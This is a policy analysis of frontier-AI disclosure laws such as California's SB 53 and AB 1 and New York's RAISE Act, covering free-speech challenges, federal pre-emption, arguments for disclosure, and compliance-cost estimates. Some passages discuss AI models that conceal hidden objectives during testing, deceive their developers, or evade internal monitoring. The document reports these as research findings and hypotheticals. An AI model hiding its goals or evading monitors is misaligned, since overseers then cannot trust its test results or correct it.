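Fixed paperwork costs are hardest on small companies. To avoid burdening startups, legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July and raised it to $500 million in September. The three trade associations then criticized the threshold for exempting small developers, saying that they could also build dangerous models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

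No revenue threshold can satisfy both complaints, because raising it exempts more small companies while lowering it covers more potentially dangerous models. Under the current threshold, a company with $600 million in revenue still has to write much the same documents as a rival a hundred times its size. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, though it has already paid to train a frontier model.

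The associations also wanted the law to include a provision ending the original developer's duties once an unaffiliated company has substantially changed its model. Other companies often modify a developer's model, especially when its weights are public. The amendments did not add such a provision, so under the enacted law a developer could be unsure whether it must report an incident involving someone else's altered version.

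The worry about freezing today's practice into law also applies to the computing threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need less than 10^26 operations. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update who was covered, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, and the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes. New York's office can write rules itself, which makes the law easier to update but harder for companies to plan for. Businesses can reasonably dislike both arrangements, but a law has to use one or the other.

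Lawyers may also write documents that tell readers very little. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. A company that promises to run a named test before every release takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate evaluation" mostly avoids. Removing the words "in specific detail" made vague drafting easier.

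Supporters can reply that the developer must still address all ten topics and summarize the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model, so readers can compare companies and notice which are evasive. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, but a vague statement need not be misleading. The state could require more detail, but that would be the kind of prescriptive law the Business Software Alliance opposed.

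### Whether compulsory disclosure violates free speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. Courts tend to be more lenient when a law requires a company to disclose facts about its own products or operations. When they apply strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

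The most relevant AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law compelled speech and forced it to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law on 4 March 2026. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He also criticized the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California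 AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A developer with concrete evidence of harm might therefore do better.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organization's brief in support of the law, which argues for a relaxed standard when a law gives the public accurate information about commercial products. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

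The same court has already ruled on two California climate-disclosure laws, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. On 9 November it let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked compulsory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

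Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test, to disclosures of a company's own emissions because it treated them as commercial information. The court applied strict scrutiny to the risk reports because they required companies to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a politically contested subject. It thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

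This reasoning could make parts of SB 53 vulnerable. A release date or a short account of an incident looks like the factual reporting that the court allowed, but an assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like a climate-risk report, because it involves judgments about events that may never happen. California could answer that the assessment concerns the developer's own product, that test results are facts, and that SB 53 lets a company state any conclusion it honestly holds. I find that answer fairly persuasive, but the climate ruling makes it less safe than it was a year earlier.

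Both rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, so neither is a final decision on whether the laws are constitutional. Developers might also regret a complete victory, because if a court struck down compulsory risk reports on the grounds that the state could regulate the danger directly, legislators might respond by doing so.

### State conflicts and federal pre-emption

A developer that operates nationally must deal with rules in California, New York and Illinois, and perhaps soon in other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also found that the states broadly agree on safety frameworks, publication, risk assessment and risk reduction, but still differ on definitions and scope.

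So far, the differences between state laws have mostly added filings rather than conflicting requirements. For example, a developer that reports an incident to every state within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The extra work comes from details such as New York's ownership statement, which must name every holder of 5 percent or more of a private company. Missing that filing can cost $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

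However, the laws could become less similar. In December 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would send state-assigned evaluators to large developers, and SB 27, which would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing resources. If either passes, a framework written for SB 53 will no longer be enough to comply with California law.

California and New York already have a limited way to avoid duplicate reporting. Each state's office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer must declare that it is using this option, and breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking the state law. The option covers only incident reports, and California accepts only federal standards, so signing the EU's Code of Practice does not qualify there.

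Federal pre-emption would go much further, replacing state rules with one national standard or with no rules at all. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override burdensome state laws.

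The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. LawAI, a legal research organization, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she decided to back a bill after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

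Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would block state rules on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people use AI.

The draft would still require a lot of paperwork from developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protections among its provisions. Samp, Tobey and colleagues add in *US Federal* that the draft would make third-party audits mandatory, a requirement the Business Software Alliance had called premature a year earlier. The draft would help companies that object to answering to several states much more than those that object to reporting itself.

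The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the bill has also drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. In December 2026, Newsweek reported that the bill's sponsors had still not formally introduced it. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

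## The case for requiring disclosure by law

Even the Great American AI Act would keep reporting duties for developers. Much of the reasoning behind those duties comes from Governor Newsom's working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's conclusions without supporting or opposing any bill. Under the group's "trust but verify" approach, the state should rely on developers' expertise because they know the technology best, make them publish what they do about risk, and give outsiders ways to check it.

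### Why more disclosure might cost little

Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how developers reduce those risks, and 15 percent for how people use the models and what effects that use has. A low average can include a few very open companies, so these scores are better evidence that disclosure is uneven than that all developers are secretive.

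Governments need such information when they buy AI systems, decide whether to add rules, and choose which companies to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues still thought policy should often favor publication over private reports to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms. SB 53 follows that advice for frameworks and transparency reports, but has developers send incident reports and summaries of internal use privately to officials.

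Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" that AI companies have not yet reached the "Pareto frontier", the point where a company can't become more transparent without giving up some security, secrecy or speed. On this view, companies could disclose more and lose almost nothing, whereas opponents tend to assume that openness requires giving up something else a company values. A company's rivals already know some of what it keeps from the public, and publishing that would barely affect competition. A general description of a risk that researchers have already demonstrated in other models gives an attacker little help. Companies also produce much of the information for their own use, so the remaining cost is mainly that of sharing it.

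This argument is convincing for the first round of disclosure. If Tamarack has already tested whether its model helps people make pathogens, it can summarize the result with little extra work. Publishing which safeguards failed, and how, would be riskier, so the argument gets weaker as a law requires more detail. Bommasani and colleagues also do not measure how far companies are from the frontier.

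They also expect careful companies to benefit from disclosure. Without checks, a careless developer can describe its safety work in the same terms as a careful one, so customers and insurers have no reason to believe either. If an independent party checks the claims, the careless developer has to improve or be seen to fall short. The careful one can also point to its record if somebody sues. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top", the phrase Amodei uses for pressure from recruits and customers.

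The mechanism needs both publication and checking, and SB 53 does much more to require publication. A large developer must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that they weren't involved at all. The law's main safeguard against false claims is its ban on misleading statements, which the attorney general can enforce only after learning that a statement was misleading.

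### Tobacco and oil companies that hid what they knew

The history of tobacco regulation supports requiring disclosure by law. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first compulsory warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each pack. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher state ones, a precedent that worries people who oppose federal pre-emption of AI laws.

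The secrecy eventually cost the tobacco companies a lot too. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that earlier disclosure would have been better for smokers and might have spared the industry some of the litigation.

The American Petroleum Institute commissioned a 1968 report that linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. A Stanford engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", and six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given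 governments this evidence when they had more time to act.

Assemblymember Alex Bores made the same comparison in *Frontier Model Safety*, a 2025 talk about New York's RAISE Act. He said a company that writes its own safety plan and gets a frightening test result should have to act on that result, unlike tobacco and oil companies, which did not act on theirs.

The comparison between cigarette companies and AI companies is weak in several places. AI developers often publicize their fears. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, whereas no cigarette company volunteered a comparable warning on its packs. Bommasani and colleagues also say explicitly that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

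Tobacco companies also did much of their damage by attacking research that was already public. A duty to publish a safety framework would not have stopped them, though a ban on misleading statements might have. On this reading, SB 53's short clause on false statements fits the tobacco case best, though it gets much less attention than the framework requirement.

A developer also can't disclose what it hasn't found out. The tobacco and oil companies had fairly firm results, while an AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a company makes, so a company that tests less has fewer bad results to report. The company's framework must also describe how it tests, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

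The comparison works best for models that a company uses only internally. If Tamarack's staff found that such a model had evaded their monitoring, nobody outside would know, and the company would have commercial reasons to stay quiet. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal use address that situation, as long as the company has assessed the risk.

Neither case shows that a disclosure law would have worked, since the companies were not subject to one. Bommasani and colleagues' success stories about pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts mostly involve governments setting product standards. They show that an industry can thrive under regulation, but they are better arguments for safety rules than for transparency.

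### Keeping a safety plan when a rival drops its own

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores also argues that competition can push a careful company to cut its safety testing. In his example, Company A spends six months on testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. Company A responds by cutting its testing to three months, then two, then one. Neither company wants a disaster, but each loses business if it is slower. A law that binds both companies lets A keep its original testing schedule.

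Bores points to New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state imposed them on financial institutions in 2017 and extended data security duties to other businesses in 2019, and Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware. But those rules set a standard of conduct, because they require companies to maintain reasonable security. The version of the RAISE Act that Bores was defending also set one, by banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The enacted version follows SB 53's "trust but verify" model, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, and has no such ban.

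Under the enacted law, Company A can still cut its testing to three months if it first rewrites its framework and publicly justifies the change. These requirements make backsliding slower and more embarrassing, but they don't stop a company that is willing to be embarrassed. The fines add little deterrence, since a million dollars is small compared with what a company could lose by falling behind in this market.

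Bores's bill was meant to fix companies' incentives, but Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, thought that stopping people from misusing models had proved technically difficult. If so, a company with excellent incentives could still fail to prevent misuse. Disclosure would not solve the technical problem, but it might keep a company from pretending to have solved it.

Many supporters describe these laws as making voluntary promises binding. California State Senator Scott Wiener's press release said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Bores described the RAISE Act as largely a copy of what companies had promised to the White House and at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls SB 53 an attempt to turn years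 of such commitments into accountability that can be monitored and enforced.

This makes it hard for companies to call the duties a heavy new burden. It also means that the law adds little unless some companies would otherwise break their promises or never make any. California's legislators thought some would. They found voluntary reporting inconsistent and declared, in the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. They named no company and gave no example in the finding, so it shows what they concluded but doesn't prove it. The companies' record on their promises is better evidence.

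Anthropic supported SB 53 out of the same fear of backsliding, but it also liked that the bill left out precise tests like those in SB 1047. Dario Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because its tests might "become out of date", according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic still wanted SB 53 to require more detail about developers' tests and safeguards and to give regulators the power to update the rules, but the final law did neither.

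Disclosure can also help governments decide what to do next. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a follow-up to the California report, warns that officials may entrench a useless rule if they act early, or be too late if they wait for proof. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime. On this view, the law could be worth having even if it made no company safer in its first year, as long as officials used what they learned. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that serious incidents reach the government. One coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the California report and has since joined Anthropic.

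### Why some supporters think disclosure is too weak

Some advocates of tougher rules worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish more documents without changing their conduct. Bommasani and colleagues answer that public documents let journalists, researchers and officials put pressure on a company together, and they recommend a concrete plan for analyzing the documents and basing decisions on them. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks, but it has no such plan for using them and gives no state office the job of judging their quality.

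A more technical objection is that outsiders cannot confirm the most important safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider a developer that wants to show its model has no hidden objective. The usual method is to give the model many tasks and watch what it does. But a model that conceals its objective during tests produces the same results as a model without a hidden objective. If both would pass equally often, a pass is not evidence of which one was tested.

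Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each, they compared the access to a model that its safety claims seem to require with the access that independent evaluators usually get, and they called the difference the "audit gap". Their scale of access runs from watching a model's outputs, through reading documents and partial access to its internals, to full access and evaluators embedded by the state. They wrote that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047, and gave it their worst rating, red, because they think its claims about catastrophic abilities need access to a model's internals that outside evaluators rarely have.

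That rating is partly a judgment about what SB 53 is for. The law requires a developer to summarize its assessments, not to prove that its model has no hidden objective, and a summary can be accurate even when the assessment is inconclusive. SB 53 also kept some fines, though smaller ones. Even so, a clean transparency report can't prove that a model is safe.

It also creates difficulties for people who want audits, because an auditor who can only see a model's outputs faces the same problem as everyone else. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Those experiments needed access to the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding such methods to evaluators' existing voluntary arrangements with developers, and don't ask for new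 mandates in the near term.

### AB 1 and independent evaluators

California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would make outside access compulsory. Its sponsors include Encode and the Secure AI Project, both of which the California State Assembly analysis also listed among the sponsors of SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the bill by a writer on AI who strongly supports it, reports that the California Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta are co-sponsors.

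The argument for the ASSURE Act starts with the Hugging Face hack. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report. A duty to report the hack would probably have depended on SB 53's clause about models that deceive their developers. Supporters of the ASSURE Act don't want the public to rely on companies to disclose such incidents voluntarily.

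AB 1 would change SB 53 in these ways:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large developer.
- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would expand to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026.
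- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.
- The training threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the EU's figure.
- A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The smaller version of Tamarack, with $50 million in revenue, would count as large if it spent that much.

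Much of this goes beyond transparency. With an emergency order, a state tells a company what to do, and the fight over AB 1 will be partly about whether a state should have that power. The evaluators are closer to SB 53's purpose, because they would check what companies disclose, as Bommasani and colleagues thought was needed.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can favor one with a reputation for being easy to please, even if the law limits financial ties between them. An early draft of the RAISE Act let developers pick their own auditors, and Illinois will let them hire theirs, with such limits. AB 1 avoids this problem by having the state assign the evaluators. ARI (2026) has proposed a similar federal system, in which the government would accredit verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk. Its plan would also set binding standards, which would give verifiers a firmer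 basis for checking a company than a framework it wrote for itself.

There may not be enough competent evaluators to assign. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that requirements such as third-party audits and comparable reports depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not spell out. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. An embedded evaluator would also see secrets that SB 53 lets companies redact, so a careless or disloyal one could do more harm than a badly written transparency report.

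### What would show each side to be wrong

Few people in this debate have said what would change their minds, but some answers follow from their arguments. A year without a catastrophe should not change anyone's mind, because every side expects catastrophes to be rare.

If even one developer clearly hid a serious danger, or quietly cut its safety work to catch up with a rival, that would refute the claim that a disclosure mandate adds nothing, but it would not show that the mandate's benefits exceed its costs.

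The California report's claim that disclosure places little burden on developers would be wrong if published documents gave attackers or competitors real help even after redaction, or if preparing the documents took up much of safety staff's time. Its claim that disclosure is useful would be wrong if several years of frameworks and reports led no customer, insurer, journalist or official to act differently. Bores's argument would fail if companies shortened their testing just as quickly under the law as before it, and published new frameworks to match.

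Those who think disclosure is too weak should reconsider if outsiders used the published documents to find dangerous practices and companies then fixed them. They should also reconsider the need for embedded evaluators if evaluators with full access for a few years found nothing important that developers had not already reported. Seth and Sankarapu would need different evidence, because they don't think a model's good behavior in tests can rule out a hidden objective. Researchers would have to plant hidden objectives in models and show that behavioral tests reliably find them, even when the models try to conceal them.

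## What compliance costs in hours and money

Opponents and supporters disagree about how burdensome the reporting duties are, but few have given a number. The most useful estimates come from the US Commerce Department, from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who got his from language models, and from The Future Society, a think tank that favors strict rules for AI. None of them covers SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. The estimates range from tens of thousands of dollars to a few million dollars a year for each company. That is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the estimates omit some costs that could be larger than the cost of the paperwork.

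### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a federal reporting rule with the same threshold California later adopted. The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if they had or planned to acquire a very large computing cluster. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions about training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results, and their answers would have stayed confidential.

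The bureau's notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It put the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15". It did not explain where the 5,000 hours came from or convert them into dollars.

Trade groups divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got about 333 hours per company, or two months of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) treats 333 hours as the most the bureau expected any company to spend. This is backwards, because if the total is fixed, the average rises as the number of companies falls, and five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

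The trade groups all thought the estimate was too low. CCIA said in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA, a software trade association, said in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that members found quarterly reporting "considerably more time-intensive". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave the best reason for doubting the figure. It said a single report would need input from the people who run the computing clusters, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand, and from the lawyers who support them.

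None of the three groups offered its own figure. Some of their members could probably have supplied one, because the bureau had sent developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. The groups also had a reason to stress the burden, since all three were asking for less frequent reports. They may still have been right, but their comments don't show whether the true figure was 400 hours or 4,000.

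Peko Wan, who runs Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company that does not develop frontier models, told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Over 333 hours, even the lower figure would be more than $1,700 an hour, so Wan must have assumed far more hours or included other expenses.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau finished the rule. Nobody ever had to comply with it, so its real cost is unknown.

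### What language models estimated for New York

In June 2025, Rinehart gave several leading language models the text of the RAISE Act and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year estimates are equivalent to about half to one and a third full-time jobs.

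The models' estimates are for the tougher early draft, which still included outside audits. New York's final law should be cheaper to comply with, but it added a transparency report for each release, regular summaries of internal use and a statement of ownership. The June figures therefore can't be treated as an upper limit for the final law.

A larger problem with the method is that different models can give very different estimates. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had used it three months earlier on the Commerce Department's rule and two California privacy rules. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours. For the Commerce rule, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs, but ChatGPT's estimate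 was below the official average of 333 and Grok's was only slightly above it. The results for the privacy rules fit his conclusion better, especially for the years after the first, when all three models gave higher figures than the state did.

Even there, Rinehart was comparing one forecast with another. If a language model and an agency disagree, either could be wrong, and we can only find out which from a record of what companies spent. No frontier developer had complied with a law like the RAISE Act when Rinehart asked the models, so they had no record to learn from. He took the idea of simulating a compliance officer from a study by Park and colleagues, but he did not base his simulation on interviews. Park and colleagues used interviews with 1,052 people to build simulations of them, then checked how well the simulations matched the real people.

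Language models can still help by listing the tasks a statute creates, including ones an agency may have forgotten, such as training staff. The spread of their answers also shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the company. Rinehart called his estimates "heroic" and offered them as a "gut check", which seems a fair description.

### From hours to dollars

Turning these hours into money takes an hourly rate, and Rinehart's March article supplies three:

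- **$56.40** is a blended rate from California's official assessment of its privacy rules. It is the plain average of the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61).
- **$100.61** is the lawyers' wage alone.
- **$395** is what contract front-end engineers charge, according to a website that collects rates from contractors.

The cheapest first year would take 1,070 hours at $56.40 an hour, or about $60,000. If lawyers did all the work and it took 2,810 hours, it would cost about $283,000. The same hours at the contractors' rate would cost about $1.1 million, which is 0.22 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's full duties begin.

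| Estimate | Hours per company | At $56.40 | At $100.61 | At $395 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, yearly average for 15 companies | 333 | $19,000 | $34,000 | $132,000 |
| RAISE draft, first year, lowest | 1,070 | $60,000 | $108,000 | $423,000 |
| RAISE draft, first year, highest | 2,810 | $158,000 | $283,000 | $1,110,000 |
| RAISE draft, later years, lowest | 280 | $16,000 | $28,000 | $111,000 |
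| RAISE draft, later years, highest | 1,600 | $90,000 | $161,000 | $632,000 |

The blended rate is surely too low for a frontier developer, because it gives an office assistant's time the same weight as a lawyer's and leaves out researchers. The rate for front-end engineers is a reasonable stand-in for expensive technical staff, although their work has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) took its highest salary for a safety tester from an Anthropic job advertisement, which offered the equivalent of about €425,000 a year. That is roughly €204 an hour before benefits, shares and overheads.

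The conclusion that paperwork is cheap depends little on the hourly rate. Even at $395 an hour, compliance would have to take four and a half times as many hours as the highest estimate to cost a company at the revenue threshold 1 percent of its revenue. For Tamarack, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, it would have to take eighteen times the highest estimate.

Dollars may be a poor measure of part of the burden, though. A developer can hire more lawyers fairly easily, but few people know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. If a testing team of ten did half of the 2,810 hours of work, it would spend almost 7 percent of its working year on documents, and the company might not be able to replace that time at any ordinary salary. The effect on safety would depend on what the team would otherwise have done and whether writing up the tests improves them.

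### What the hours leave out

Burden-hour estimates cover the time staff spend collecting, writing up and sending information. They usually leave out the work being reported on, and for a frontier developer the largest part of that work is testing.

The Future Society estimated how much testing each model would cost a developer, beyond its existing practice, under the strictest text then being negotiated for the EU's AI Act, Article 28b of the European Parliament's version. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed five extra staff for three months, three of them operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year and two of them highly paid testers. That comes to about €362,500. It also assumed that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power.

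At 10^26 operations, the American threshold, the estimate has three parts:

- internal evaluations: €644,000
- external evaluations, including a second round after a failed first one: €410,000
- technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for making sure the rules are followed: €360,000

Compliance costs total about €1.4 million per model. The Future Society called this negligible, at 0.07 percent of an investment of nearly €2 billion.

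That percentage looks smaller than it should, because the €2 billion includes the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, which a company can reuse for its next model. The same €1.4 million is 3.4 percent of the €41 million that The Future Society allowed for a year of developers' labor. The absolute figure is more informative. If Tamarack released four new models in a year and repeated all the evaluations each time, it would spend about €4.6 million, still a fraction of a percent of its revenue.

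The figures are also old and rough. The Future Society based them on interviews with people at AI companies and testing organizations, and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. External evaluations were especially hard to price because academics and nonprofits did most of them, often for less than a commercial firm would charge. The enacted AI Act and the Code of Practice have since replaced Article 28b, and they include duties the estimate leaves out, such as incident reporting. The Future Society used its result to argue for stricter rules, although it tried to err on the high side by using San Francisco salaries.

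Other costs missing from the table are harder to estimate. The law only requires a company to describe how it protects its unreleased weights, but a company with poor security might decide to improve it before publishing the description. That could cost far more than everything in the table, though supporters of the law would count the spending as a success.

Outside lawyers charge much more than the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers' wages. A developer will probably want their help with its first framework, because a careless promise can lead to a fine, and again whenever it has to decide whether an event is reportable.

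The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers for supervision could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. If an office spent $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would owe $500,000, almost as much as the highest figure in the table for a later year. California did not adopt such a fee, so its taxpayers cover the state's work. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked SB 53 as having fiscal effects, but its analysis gives no amount for the state or for developers. The analysis also quotes three trade associations, including CCIA, as saying the bill "imposes significant costs" on responsible models, again without an amount.

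A delayed release could cost more than all of these. Tamarack earns about $38 million a week. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, each week of delay would cost nearly $4 million in sales, more than three times the highest paperwork estimate. SB 53 has no waiting period or approval step, so it should delay a release only when the transparency report isn't ready. Laws that require outside testing before release, as California's AB 1 might, carry a much larger risk of delay.

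A company that complies pays no penalties, so they aren't a cost of compliance, but they do affect how much a company spends on checking its work. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, slightly less than the highest first-year cost in the table. Each missing document or broken promise could be a separate violation, so a company that ignored the law to save money could be fined more than $1 million in total.

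### Total cost and added cost

The total cost of a duty is everything a company spends on the required activity, while the added cost is only the part it would not have spent without the law. The difference is large for frontier developers because the leading companies were testing their models and publishing system cards before any statute required them to.

Suppose Tamarack spends $3 million testing a model and $100,000 writing up the results. If it would have done all the testing and published half of the write-up without the law, the total cost is $3.1 million, but the cost added by the law is $50,000. Opponents of the law can accurately quote the first figure, and supporters can accurately quote the second.

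Federal guidance directs agencies to leave customary business practices out of their estimates of burden hours, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018). By that standard, if Anthropic was right that SB 53 mostly formalized what leading companies already did, the law would add little cost for them. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having approaches similar to its own.

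Anthropic could speak with authority only about itself, and the companies it named had the most developed practices. A newer company that has just passed $500 million in revenue may not yet have a framework, an anonymous reporting channel or published risk assessments. Its added cost would be close to the full cost of compliance, and it would have less revenue to pay for it.

The baseline can also change. A developer that published its risk assessments voluntarily in 2025 might prefer to stop by 2028. From then on, the cost of continuing would be an added cost of the law, even though the company's routine had not changed. This makes it hard for supporters to argue both that the law costs developers almost nothing and that it stops them from abandoning their safety work, because a law that keeps a company running expensive tests it would otherwise drop imposes the cost of those tests. Supporters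 can consistently say that the added cost is small while developers would do the work voluntarily, and that it will rise when developers would rather stop.

### Where the 17 percent and the €400,000 come from

Two figures that people often cite to argue that AI regulation is expensive were not about frontier developers, because the EU's proposed AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models when the figures were published. The figures are that the Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI, or €400,000 for a single product. Both go back to a study that the research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, wrote for the European Commission, which published it on 21 April 2021, as DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported.

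The study was about "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students or decides who gets into a school. It estimated that compliance would raise the cost of such a system by up to 17 percent if the company had previously met none of the requirements. It assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then published a much larger estimate. Mueller announced it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which also gave the €400,000 figure for a small or medium-sized business. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (September 2021), CEPS objected that the Center had probably multiplied 17 percent by all expected investment in AI, as if every system were high-risk and no company already did any of the required work. If a tenth of that investment went to high-risk systems, the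 same calculation would give about €3 billion, and existing good practice would reduce that further.

CEPS also identified the probable source of the €400,000 figure. Its study had estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance is €401,400. A company starting without such a system could pay that much in its first year, but it would not pay for the setup again with its next product.

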